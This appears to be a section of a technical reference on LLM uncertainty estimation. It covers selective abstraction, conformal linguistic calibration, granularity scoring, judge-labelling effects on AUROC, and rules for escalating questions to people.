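Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, who had earlier proposed that climbing rule, applied the idea to long answers. Their method, selective abstraction, has five steps:

1. Split the model's answer into separate claims.
2. Ask the model how confident it is in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, have the model write a series of vaguer versions and rate those too.
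4. Keep the most specific version above the threshold, or drop the claim if there is none.
5. Join the claims into a text again.

They tested it on GPT-5.2, two open OpenAI models and two Qwen3 models, asking for biographies and for explanations of topics in 38 fields. They measured risk as the share of claims without support in Wikipedia, and coverage as the share of the original information that the final text kept.

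At the same coverage, DRAG's risk was higher than selective abstraction's by an average of 16 points on biographies and 26 points on the other topics. Simply asking the model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty did better than DRAG, but the risk was still 12 and 10 points higher than with selective abstraction. Yona and colleagues designed DRAG for short questions, and these results don't show that it fails on those. Requiring consistency across five long texts can remove a lot of sound material, because the texts differ in what they mention as well as in what they assert.

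Making claims vaguer also worked better than deleting them. Averaged over all levels of coverage, risk was 21 per cent lower on biographies and 13 per cent lower on the other topics. Deletion is still an option for long texts, though it leaves nothing when a question has only one answer. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to drop its least certain details until the text meets a target for accuracy. At the strictest target, 23.6 per cent of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none of the outputs from the untrained versions.

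Selective abstraction doesn't sample repeatedly, so it doesn't test semantic entropy or related methods. For one model, Goren and colleagues compared the stated confidences with scores based on token probabilities, and the stated confidences ranked claims better (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.69).

### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use repeated samples to produce a series of vaguer claims, and labelled questions to choose among them. Their method works as follows:

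1. Sample 100 answers to the question.
2. Have a language model list the distinct answers, and count how many samples fall under each.
3. Start a set with the most frequent answer.
4. Enlarge the set by adding the answers closest in meaning to those already in it, until it holds 20 per cent of the samples, then 30 per cent, and so on up to all of them.
5. For each set, have a language model write a claim that covers every answer in the set and excludes the others.
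6. Choose the share of samples that the claim must cover, using questions with known answers.

Step 4 goes by closeness because frequency alone can produce sets that no natural claim describes. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 occurred more often. Applied to the birth date example, steps 3 to 5 might give these claims:

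| Share of samples | Answer added | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22 March 1958 | She was born on 22 March 1958 |
| 70% | 19 May 1958 | She was born in the spring of 1958 |
| 90% | 15 August 1958 | She was born in 1958 |
| 100% | 3 June 1961 | She was born between 1958 and 1961 |

The prompt for step 5 presents the set as the belief of someone who thinks some answers could be right and others are definitely wrong. Without this framing, the language model often wrote a claim that didn't cover the answers it recognized as false.

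The method suits mutually exclusive answers, but not sampled answers that are already nested. In the birthplace example, a set might contain "Paris" and "France" but not "Lyon". Any claim that covers "France" also covers "Lyon", so the method would first need to convert the answers to the same level of detail.

### Why the threshold needs learn-then-test

The usual conformal cut-off works only if an output, once correct, stays correct at every higher setting, as it does when each set of answers contains the one before. The sets in this method are nested, but the claims describing them may not be, because a language model words each claim separately. Suppose the correct answer is Marseille. For a set containing Paris and Lyon, the model might write "a city in France", which is correct. If Brussels is added, it might write "an inland city in western Europe", which is wrong, although it covers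 more of the samples.

Jiang and colleagues therefore use learn-then-test, a procedure that checks each threshold separately:

1. Fix a limit on the error rate, such as 40 per cent, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5 per cent.
2. For each threshold, measure how often the resulting claims are wrong on labelled questions.
3. Calculate how likely an error rate this low would be if the true rate were above the limit. This is the p-value.
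4. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, allowing for the number of thresholds tested.
5. Use the lowest threshold that remains, because it usually gives the most specific claims.

With 1,000 labelled questions and an error limit of 40 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or 0.007, for a threshold with an observed error rate of 35 per cent. For a threshold with an observed rate of 38 per cent, the p-value is 0.45, so that threshold fails even though its observed rate is below the limit. Jiang and colleagues use a tighter bound but the same reasoning. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only on average.

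Goren and colleagues set their threshold with the ordinary conformal rule, which assumes that a claim stays right as it gets vaguer. They checked 582 steps from one version of a claim to the next. In 96 per cent of them, the new version was less specific and followed from the one before. The average risk also came close to its target in their tests. The few faulty steps still weaken the formal guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that claims are exchangeable, which weakens it further because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

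### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had the larger GPT-4o write the claims. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and GPT-4o answers only 38.2 per cent correctly. The researchers tested error limits from 55 to 95 per cent, so the method guaranteed an accuracy of only 5 to 45 per cent. Accuracy on new questions was at or just above the guaranteed minimum, so the claims were hardly vaguer than the guarantee required.

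On 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, where the model is much more accurate to begin with, vaguer claims were again right more often and the guarantee again held. When Jiang and colleagues simply asked the same model to make its claims less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" and missed the requested level of accuracy.

They also report that the method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o's 38.2 per cent is for specific answers, while their marking scheme counts any true generalisation as correct. Under the scheme's instructions, "Somebody wrote it" is a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The experiments show that the method can control the error rate, but they don't measure how informative the remaining claims are.

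### Granuscore: measuring how coarse an answer is

GRANOLA QA measures informativeness only where someone has already listed the reference answers. *Granuscore* introduces a measure of the same name that needs no such list. It scores a text from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

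The measure places each noun phrase in an embedding space trained on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. General terms lie near the centre and specific ones further out. A second model, trained on the ordered answers in GRANOLA QA, combines the phrase's distance from the centre with comparisons to 999 fixed reference terms. The measure converts the result to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns and, for longer texts, averages over the phrases.

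The main validation used answers from GRANOLA QA that did not occur in training, and measured how often each method put two answers in the right order.

| Method | Any two answers | Answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Distance from the centre only | 80.8% | 87.9% |
| Granuscore | 83.8% | 89.0% |

Most of the performance comes from the distance alone, which involves no training on these answers. That is reassuring, because a language model wrote the reference orderings and some of them are wrong. In a test without such labels, the introduction scored as coarser than the related-work section, as expected, in 69 per cent of 1,000 scientific papers. No study has yet compared the scores directly with people's judgements of granularity.

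Granuscore can't show whether an answer is too specific to be safe. In tests on newer open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, the difference in score between the model's answer and the reference answer predicted failure with a modest AUROC of 0.62, and a deployed system has no reference answer to compare with. The measure is more useful for checking how much detail a method such as DRAG loses, or for comparing answers at the same level of detail.

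### Trivial claims, shared errors and clumsy wording

Claims can become trivial as they get vaguer. At a strict threshold, selective abstraction reduced a biography of the film director George Cukor to vague statements, such as that he was "an older adult" at the end of his life. It also turned advice about a silent friend into "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

Goren and colleagues measure this loss with their formula for a node's coverage in a taxonomy, but they count real people or things in Wikidata instead of leaves. Scores fall as claims become less specific, from 0.39 for "born in London" to 0.28 for "born in England" and zero for "is a person". Yona and colleagues use a simpler test that a system could apply before replying. They treat an answer as trivial if one could give it without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth" when the question is where someone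 was born. A system can also set the least specific level that the user would accept and say "I don't know" if no answer at that level has enough support.

Coarsening doesn't help with an error that the samples share. If the truth is Paris but all ten samples give Lyon, DRAG returns "Lyon". If they split between Rome and Milan, it returns "Italy", which is also wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that many false answers come with high certainty, including low semantic entropy, even when the model has the right information. Stated confidence has the same weakness. With the threshold at 75, the Cukor biography still dated his death to 11 August 1993, more than ten years after he died in January 1983. Raising the threshold to 98 removed the date and over 80 per cent of the original information, yet 17 per cent of the remaining claims lacked support.

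Claims also become clumsy when they have to cover unrelated alternatives. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on their rewritten claims to adjust a single claim to a requested level of confidence. It sensibly left the founding date of the United States alone and changed "born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". But at the next level, the same birthday became "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The number of matches a cricketer played became "a positive integer". Another birth date became a statement that no information about it was available, which doesn't follow from the original claim and may be false.

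When no useful category contains the alternatives, a short list is often better than a broader claim. The judges in the taxonomy study, for example, preferred "ram or bighorn" to "bovid". If the samples are split between 1958 and 1985, "1958 or 1985" gives the user much more information than "the second half of the twentieth century" and shows them which two years to check.

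## Testing whether a score finds wrong answers

A system that gives vaguer answers when it is in doubt needs a score that is high when its specific answer is wrong. Researchers check this on questions with reference answers. The outcome depends partly on how they mark a reply such as "France" when the reference is "Paris". (Worked examples without a named source are again this reference's own arithmetic.)

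### The usual test

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested evidential semantic entropy (EVSE) in five steps, and Dong and colleagues tested logical graph uncertainty (LGU) in much the same way.

1. Sample several answers at a temperature of 1, so that they vary, and compute the uncertainty score from them.
2. Generate one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model nearly always choose its most probable words.
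3. Ask another language model whether this last answer matches the reference, and label it right or wrong.
4. Repeat for several hundred questions.
5. Compute AUROC and AUARC from the scores and labels.

With only a few questions, AUROC and AUARC can be calculated by hand. In AUROC, a tie between a wrong and a right answer counts as half. AUARC is the average of the accuracies of the least uncertain answer, the least uncertain two, the least uncertain three and so on.

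### When a true answer counts as wrong

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues told the judge, GPT-4o mini, to reply yes or no to the question "does the proposed answer mean the same as the expected answer?" Dong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a similar question. A judge that follows the instruction literally will mark "France" wrong when the expected answer is "Paris", even if the composer was born in Paris. A more lenient judge may accept it. It is also unclear how a judge would mark an answer that is more specific than the expected one, such as "1 October 1998" when the expected answer is "in 1998".

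The choice can reverse the ranking of two scores. Suppose a model answers four questions, two about dates of birth and two about birthplaces.

| Samples | Answer judged | Truth | LGU | EVSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1958 9, 1958 1 | 22 March 1958 | 22 March 1958 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1961 9, 3 June 1961 1 | 1961 | 3 June 1961 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Paris 9, Lyon 1 | Paris | Paris | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Paris 8, Lyon 2 | Paris | Rome | 1.00 | 0.50 |

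Only the label for "1961" is in doubt.

| Label for "1961" | AUROC, LGU | AUROC, EVSE | AUARC, LGU | AUARC, EVSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.63 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Right | 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

EVSE does better than LGU if "1961" is labelled wrong, and worse if it is labelled right. The appropriate label depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to catch false statements should label "1961" right, while someone who needs the day should label it wrong. EVSE's AUARC is higher when "1961" is labelled right, even though its ranking is worse, because three of the four answers are then right instead of two. AUARCs computed with different labels are therefore not comparable.

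On real questions the effect is smaller, but it can still matter. When Yona and colleagues marked PaLM 2-M's ordinary answers at several levels of detail, about 50 per cent were wrong and 5 per cent were right but coarser than the best reference. A strict judge would label all 55 per cent wrong, so one in eleven of the "wrong" answers would be true. Suppose two scores are equally good at ranking false answers above those the judge marks right, but at ranking coarse answers above them, one has an AUROC of 0.8 and the other 0.5. The first score's overall AUROC will be higher by 0.3/11, or 0.027, which is more than EVSE's average lead of 0.018 over semantic entropy.

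A simple remedy is to label each answer as right, true but too coarse, or false. Researchers can then report how well a score distinguishes false answers from right ones, and separately report how it ranks the coarse answers. Reference answers at several levels of detail make this labelling easier.

### How labelling errors affect the ranking

Judges also make plain mistakes. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language*, distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. If a judge flips each label with probability p, regardless of the answer, the measured AUROC becomes

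AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p at 10 per cent, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.75 falls to 0.70. Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same rule, so with enough questions the ranking stays the same. (The formula is exact when half the answers are wrong.)

Systematic labelling mistakes affect some kinds of answer more than others, and they can change which uncertainty score ranks higher. The effect grows with the number of mislabelled answers and with how differently the scores rank those answers. In a test of LGU against EVSE, coarse answers are a problem on both counts, because many of them are mislabelled and the two scores treat them in nearly opposite ways.

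Ielanskyi and colleagues also measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient labelling method. They counted how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the labelling method that suited that score best. The top-three rate rose from 12.5 to 33 per cent for semantic entropy and from 12.5 to 44 per cent for perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens. Even for answer length, a crude baseline, the rate rose from 31 to 56 per cent.

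Some tests use a similarity measure instead of a judge and count an answer as right if its similarity to the reference exceeds a threshold. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied this threshold for Llama 2 13B on CoQA and found that one score could rank at the top or the bottom depending on the threshold. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) reports similar instability in AUARC for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

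Nested answers make it harder to label answers right or wrong by their similarity to a reference. If the reference is "22 March 1958", ROUGE-L gives the true answer "1958" a similarity of 0.5 and the false answer "22 May 1958" a similarity of 0.67, so no threshold accepts the true answer and rejects the false one. At a threshold of 0.3, which Kuhn and colleagues used, both count as right. Only the false answer counts as right at 0.6, and neither does at 0.7.

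Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and instructions and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimated AUROC can reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halves it. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share. For example, if every judge has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, all of them may reject "France".

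Liu and colleagues avoid judges by presenting the options of multiple-choice questions as if the model had written them. For the question "Climate is generally described in terms of what?", the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions", and the dataset already records which is correct. This works for scores that rate a particular answer, but not for semantic entropy, LGU and EVSE, which give one figure per question and so would be the same for every option. Multiple-choice questions also rarely include a true but coarser option, so someone would have to add them to test how scores handle nesting.

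### A controlled test with two answers

Before running a benchmark, one can check whether a score responds to how two answers are related. Suppose a model gives two answers, each half the time. The pair could be "Paris" and "It's Paris" (equivalent), "Paris" and "France" (nested), "a painter" and "a Frenchman" (overlapping), or "Paris" and "Lyon" (contradictory). The table assumes that the NLI model makes no errors. KLE stands for kernel language entropy, used here with its default heat kernel.

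| Score | Equivalent | Nested | Overlapping | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| LGU | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| EVSE | 0 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KLE | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Chance that two random answers contradict each other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Semantic entropy detects only whether answers are equivalent. LGU separates nested, overlapping and contradictory answers, but it gives a nested pair the same score as two wordings of one answer, so the score does not reflect that half the samples omit the city. EVSE gives nested answers a moderate score, but it treats "a painter" and "a Frenchman" as competing answers. The chance of contradiction does not measure vagueness. Only KLE gives all four pairs different scores.

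EVSE's failure on overlapping answers is hard to fix. To allow for the overlap, the frame would need three possibilities: a French painter, a non-French painter, and a Frenchman who is not a painter. EVSE would then be 1.04, higher than for two contradictory answers, because each answer leaves two possibilities open. A measure of conflict, such as Yager's, would be zero with the same frame.

The test also exposes errors in an implementation. If LGU returns 0.69 for "Paris" and "France", the NLI model has probably missed the entailment. If it returns 1.39, the model has classified the two as contradictory. Passing the test shows that a score matches its definition, but labelled questions are needed to check whether it finds wrong answers.

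### How common nested answers are

How much the treatment of nesting matters depends on how often nesting occurs. The share of questions for which Dong and colleagues found a one-way entailment varied widely between the eight models, and the figure given earlier is an average.

| Question set | Lowest share | Highest share | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39% (Llama-2-13b-chat) | 90% (Falcon-7b-instruct) | 62% |
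| SQuAD | 83% (Llama-2-13b-chat) | 99% (Falcon-7b) | 93% |
| BioASQ | 62% (Gemma-2-9b) | 97% (Falcon-7b-instruct) | 75% |
| Natural Questions | 73% (Llama-2-13b-chat) | 99% (Falcon-7b-instruct) | 89% |

The range on TriviaQA suggests that the figures depend on how varied a model's answers are as well as on the questions. More distinct answers form more pairs that could be linked.

Each pair of answers the NLI model compares is another chance for an error. Ten distinct answers form 45 pairs. If the model wrongly reported a one-way entailment in 2 per cent of pairs, and the errors were independent, 60 per cent of questions with ten distinct answers would have at least one false link. With five distinct answers, 18 per cent would. Paraphrases add more false links. If the model detects each direction of an equivalence 95 per cent of the time, nearly one equivalent pair in ten will look nested.

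Some links are logically correct but have little to do with the level of detail the user wants. Answers written as complete sentences can include remarks the user did not ask for. In the Cassandra example, Dong and colleagues credit LGU with recognising that "the god of prophecy, apollo" entails "Apollo", but they also describe the answers as semantically equivalent. Both answers name the same god, whereas "Paris" and "France" give different amounts of the information the user requested.

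A modest check by hand could separate these cases:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from those with a link and 100 from those without.
2. Show two people each question with its sampled answers, in random order and without the NLI labels.
3. Have them mark each pair of answers as equivalent, nested, overlapping or contradictory. For nested pairs, they also note whether the extra detail answers the question.
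4. Measure how often the two people agree, and settle the remaining cases by discussion.
5. Estimate how many linked questions contain real nesting and how many unlinked ones contain nesting that the NLI model missed.

Suppose 60 per cent of the linked questions and 10 per cent of the unlinked ones had real nesting. The average share on TriviaQA would fall from 64 per cent to 42 per cent (0.64 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.1). With 200 linked questions, the 60 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

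Even an accurate count of questions with nested answers would not show how much nesting affects their scores. A sample with nine "Paris" and one "France" counts the same as the birthplace sample (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once), although the chance that two randomly drawn answers are nested is 0.18 in the first and 0.54 in the second. The average of this chance across questions would be more informative.

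### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Handling nested answers better does not help a score detect a false answer that the model gives every time. This is Chen and colleagues' main argument against current uncertainty scores, which they regard as forms of clustering. Clustering can show how closely a model's answers agree, but not whether they are correct.

They also object that the scores differ in which questions they mark as uncertain. The small overlap between semantic entropy and the symmetric Laplacian score, mentioned earlier, comes from a wider comparison that used Qwen2.5-32B on the science questions of QASC. The comparison included P(true), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. The table shows the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists of uncertain questions, which is the number of questions on both lists divided by the number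 on either. The last row gives the value expected for two random lists.

| Scores compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and Laplacian | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Laplacian and P(true) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

Semantic entropy and P(true) agree only slightly more than chance, so a company that switched from one to the other would send mostly different questions for review. Each score may catch errors that the other misses, so low overlap does not show that either is bad. Ties may also lower the overlap. Semantic entropy takes few distinct values when computed by counting a handful of samples, so the cut-off may fall among questions with equal scores.

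*The Confidence Manifold* provides stronger evidence by testing semantic entropy on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across four models. Qwen2-7B's average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five samples, so its answers were almost as consistent when it was wrong. A classifier trained on the same model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contained some information about which answers were right that was missing from the samples.

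The comparison is not quite fair to semantic entropy. The evaluation used right and wrong answers from the dataset for each question, instead of grading the models' answers. Semantic entropy is computed only from the question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The classifier read the activations for each answer and was trained on labelled examples.

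Defenders of these scores have two main replies, both of which Chen and colleagues discuss. The first is that an uncertainty score should reflect what the model believes. If training has given a model a firm but false belief, a low score describes the model accurately, and the training is at fault. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claimed only that semantic entropy detects confabulations, the errors that change from one sample to the next. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction but argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the model believes.

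The other reply is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. Farquhar and colleagues' tests support this, with semantic entropy averaging an AUROC of 0.79. The tests used correctness labels, so a score that measured stability unrelated to truth would have reached only about 0.5. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard case. In a separate comparison in *The Confidence Manifold*, P(true) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

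Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate such averages, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model never varies its right answers, varies 70 per cent of its wrong ones and repeats the other 30 per cent identically. Semantic entropy then has an AUROC of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, higher than in most published tests. Yet no threshold can catch the repeated errors without also rejecting every right answer. The score would help reduce errors, but it would be a poor basis for assuming that a consistent answer is safe.

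Chen and colleagues propose measuring how many errors a score catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of right answers. This would expose the weakness, but it needs much larger tests. One false alarm among 1,000 right answers already reaches the limit, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used only 500 questions per dataset.

### Which models the tests used

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by current standards. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested EVSE on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The newest model Dong and colleagues tested was Qwen3-32B. The TruthfulQA comparison used Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and two versions of GPT-2.

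Results from Zhao and colleagues (on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash) and Goloburda and colleagues (on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6) suggest that sampling still gives useful information about newer models, but neither study tested LGU or EVSE.

Labelling errors matter more when the model is usually right, which is another problem with rerunning the old benchmarks on a stronger model. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge mislabels 5 per cent of answers at random. The judge will label 95 answers wrong, but half of them will actually be right. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 will then have a measured AUROC of only 0.65. If the model were right half the time, the same judge would reduce the measured AUROC only to 0.77. Checking the 95 answers by hand would remove most of this error and show how many of them were true but less specific than the reference.

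## Deciding when to pass a question to a person

An uncertainty score can rank questions well and still leave open which of them a system should answer. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what it costs to involve a person. Nested answers add another choice, since a system that is unsure of "Paris" may be able to reply "France" instead of escalating the question (passing it to a person or a stronger system). (Worked examples without a named source are again this reference's own arithmetic.)

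### Chow's rule

In selective prediction, a model declines some cases so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes the model's performance by coverage, which here means the share of cases it answers, and selective risk, which is its error rate on those cases.

A model can choose between answering and declining by comparing their expected penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for declining. If the most probable answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is better when p exceeds 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of possible answers. If c is 0.2, the model should answer only when p is above 0.8. The decision depends only on whether p is above this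 threshold, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Geifman and El-Yaniv object that penalties are often hard to specify, for instance when an autopilot must decide whether to hand control back to the driver. They prefer to fix an acceptable error rate and answer as many cases as that rate allows. This avoids having to set a penalty for errors, but it doesn't determine how much a true but vaguer answer is worth.

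### Three choices instead of two

In the birthplace example (Paris four times, France three, Lyon twice, Europe once), dividing the vague answers equally among the places they cover gives Paris a probability of 0.525 and France 0.975. Suppose a correct city is worth 1, a correct country 0.6, an error −2 and escalation 0.2. Escalation is worth less than a right answer because people take time and make mistakes. If a person names the right city 90 per cent of the time, subtracting 0.5 for their time makes escalation worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

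| Reply | User who can use the country | User who needs the city |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.525 × 1 − 0.475 × 2 = −0.43 | −0.43 |
| "France" | 0.975 × 0.6 − 0.025 × 2 = 0.54 | 0.975 × 0 − 0.025 × 2 = −0.05 |
| Escalate | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The system should tell the first user "France" and pass the second user's question to a person. A fixed threshold on semantic entropy can't do this, because the entropy is 1.28 for both users. If the threshold is below 1.28, both questions go to a person, and if it is above 1.28, the system answers both.

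With these payoffs, replying with a city is better than escalating if the city's probability is above 0.73, and replying with a country is better than escalating if the country's probability is above 0.85. The country needs a higher probability because a correct country is worth less than a correct city. A reply can pass its threshold without being the best one. If Paris had a probability of 0.8 and France still had 0.975, "Paris" would be worth 0.40 and "France" 0.54. The climbing rule for taxonomies, which stops at the first category above a single threshold, could stop at "Paris" here even though "France" is the better reply.

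Dividing the vague answers equally is an assumption, but it affects the decision for only one of the two users. The belief and plausibility worked out earlier put the probability of Paris between 0.4 and 0.8, and that of France between 0.9 and 1. "France" is the best reply for the first user throughout these ranges. For the second user, "Paris" is worth −0.80 if its probability is 0.4 and 0.40 if it is 0.8, so whether to escalate depends on the assumption. Asking the model again, explicitly for the city, would help more here than changing the formula.

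### When the vaguer answer is enough to act on

In the earlier tumour example from Goren and colleagues, a model reading a brain scan gives three malignant types a probability of 0.33 each. An ordinary selective classifier with a threshold above 0.33 rejects the case, although the model gives a 99 per cent probability that the tumour is malignant. The patient needs urgent care whichever of the three malignant types it is. If the remaining 1 per cent belongs to a single benign type, the entropy is 1.14 over the four types but only 0.06 over "malignant" and "benign".

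A doctor should see this scan in any case, so the system should escalate it and also report the vaguer answer. *AT-CXR* (2025), a design for sorting chest X-rays, similarly combines escalation with an answer. It accepts a case if repeated runs on altered copies of the image agree with enough confidence. Otherwise it runs several other models, and if their outputs also disagree, it queues the case for a person with a suggested label and the reasons for it.

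A specific answer can be wrong and still good enough for its purpose. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign four-digit occupation codes to 36,062 job descriptions. Each digit narrows the occupation. Only 42.6 per cent of the full codes were right, but researchers use the codes to look up workers' exposure to hazards such as silica dust, and 89.9 to 98.6 per cent of those exposure assessments were right. Sending every doubtful code to a person would therefore waste much of that person's time. Human coders agreed with each other only 51 to 56 per cent of the time, so a second opinion would often not settle the code. However, if few jobs involve a given hazard, a system can score highly by nearly always reporting no exposure, so errors on exposed workers should be counted separately.

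Nested answers can also require different actions. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and answers "stroke" six times and "ischaemic stroke", meaning one caused by a clot, four times. The answers don't contradict each other, and logical graph uncertainty is zero. But "stroke" requires a brain scan to find out which kind it is, while "ischaemic stroke" may lead to treatment with a drug that dissolves clots. That drug can help after an ischaemic stroke but can be fatal if the stroke was caused by a bleed, so it would be dangerous to count the six vague answers as support for the specific one.

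The scan is an example of another option, getting more information before deciding. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three language models diagnose a case, request one more item of evidence, or defer to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness, for a total of 200 situations. The models chose directly, without repeated sampling, and at least two of them chose differently in 137 of the 200. With all the evidence revealed, Qwen still requested more in half the cases, although nothing in its input showed that none was left. Compared with a plain choice between diagnosing and abstaining, the extra option prevented some of Qwen's wrong diagnoses but also some of its right ones.

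### Calibrating the frequencies

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The share of samples that give a particular answer can differ greatly from the probability that the answer is right. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* compared four models that extracted data from research papers on AI for brain imaging. When all four agreed, their answer was right 85.8 per cent of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly with item difficulty.

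| Type of item | Right when all four models agreed |
|---|---|
| Simple | 96.6% |
| Medium | 73.2% |
| Complex | 38.1% |

With the payoffs above, giving a unanimous answer would be better than passing the question to a person for simple items, slightly worse for medium ones, and much worse for complex ones. The answers came from four different models rather than repeated samples from one, but samples from one model are, if anything, more likely to share an error.

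The remedy is to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are right, and to set the thresholds from that.

1. Collect labelled questions like those the system will receive, and sample answers to them in the same way.
2. At each level of detail, group the questions by the share of samples that support the leading answer.
3. Measure how often that answer is right in each group, and use this figure in place of the share of samples. Where there are enough questions, do this separately for each type of question.
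4. Try different thresholds for the specific and the vaguer answer, add up the payoffs, and keep the best pair.
5. Freeze the thresholds and test them once on new questions.

Step 2 needs separate levels because the model may be well calibrated for countries and overconfident about cities. Step 3 needs a fair number of labels. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions in a group right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below the city threshold of 0.73.

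Someone who would rather set a target error rate than assign payoffs can use Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm. Like learn-then-test, it checks several thresholds on labelled cases and corrects for the number tried. In one test, it used about 5,000 labelled images of everyday objects and animals to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate within 2 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The classifier then answered 84.7 per cent of new images, and 1.5 per cent of those answers were wrong.

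Like the earlier guarantees, this one holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Langezaal and colleagues report that earlier tools for coding occupations reached 46 to 79 per cent accuracy on data like their training data, but 17 to 26 per cent on other datasets. A threshold set on data from one hospital or survey may therefore fail on data from another.

Developers have also tried simpler ways to decide when a model should abstain. One is to tell the model in the prompt how its responses will be scored. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, *I-CALM* (2026) found that stating the reward for abstaining improved a model's choice of which questions to answer more than the paper's other instructions did. Another way is to have the model review the cases it is unsure about. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026)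 tested this on models that select papers for medical reviews. The models changed none of their decisions, and the paper recommends passing such cases to a person.

Passing questions to a stronger system before involving a person can save people's time. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a model that is cheap to run judges other models' answers and passes a case to a more capable model only when its confidence is too low. *ConfTriage* (2026) combines a language model that assesses lung nodules with a specialised image model. The language model handled 76.5 per cent of cases and passed the rest to the image model, and the combination did better than either model alone.

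### Counting needless escalations and missed errors separately

Accuracy on the cases a system keeps doesn't show how many errors it let through or how often it passed a case to a person unnecessarily. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, an eye-clinic study, gives enough detail to count both. The system scores eye scans to decide whether a patient with a form of macular degeneration needs an injection. The researchers tested passing scans to a person when the estimated probability of an injection was between 20 and 80 per cent, which amounts to Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.2 for each scan passed on. The score comes from an image model, not from repeated sampling. The table is calculated from the published totals.

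| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 298 | 25 |
| Passed to a person | 53 | 36 |

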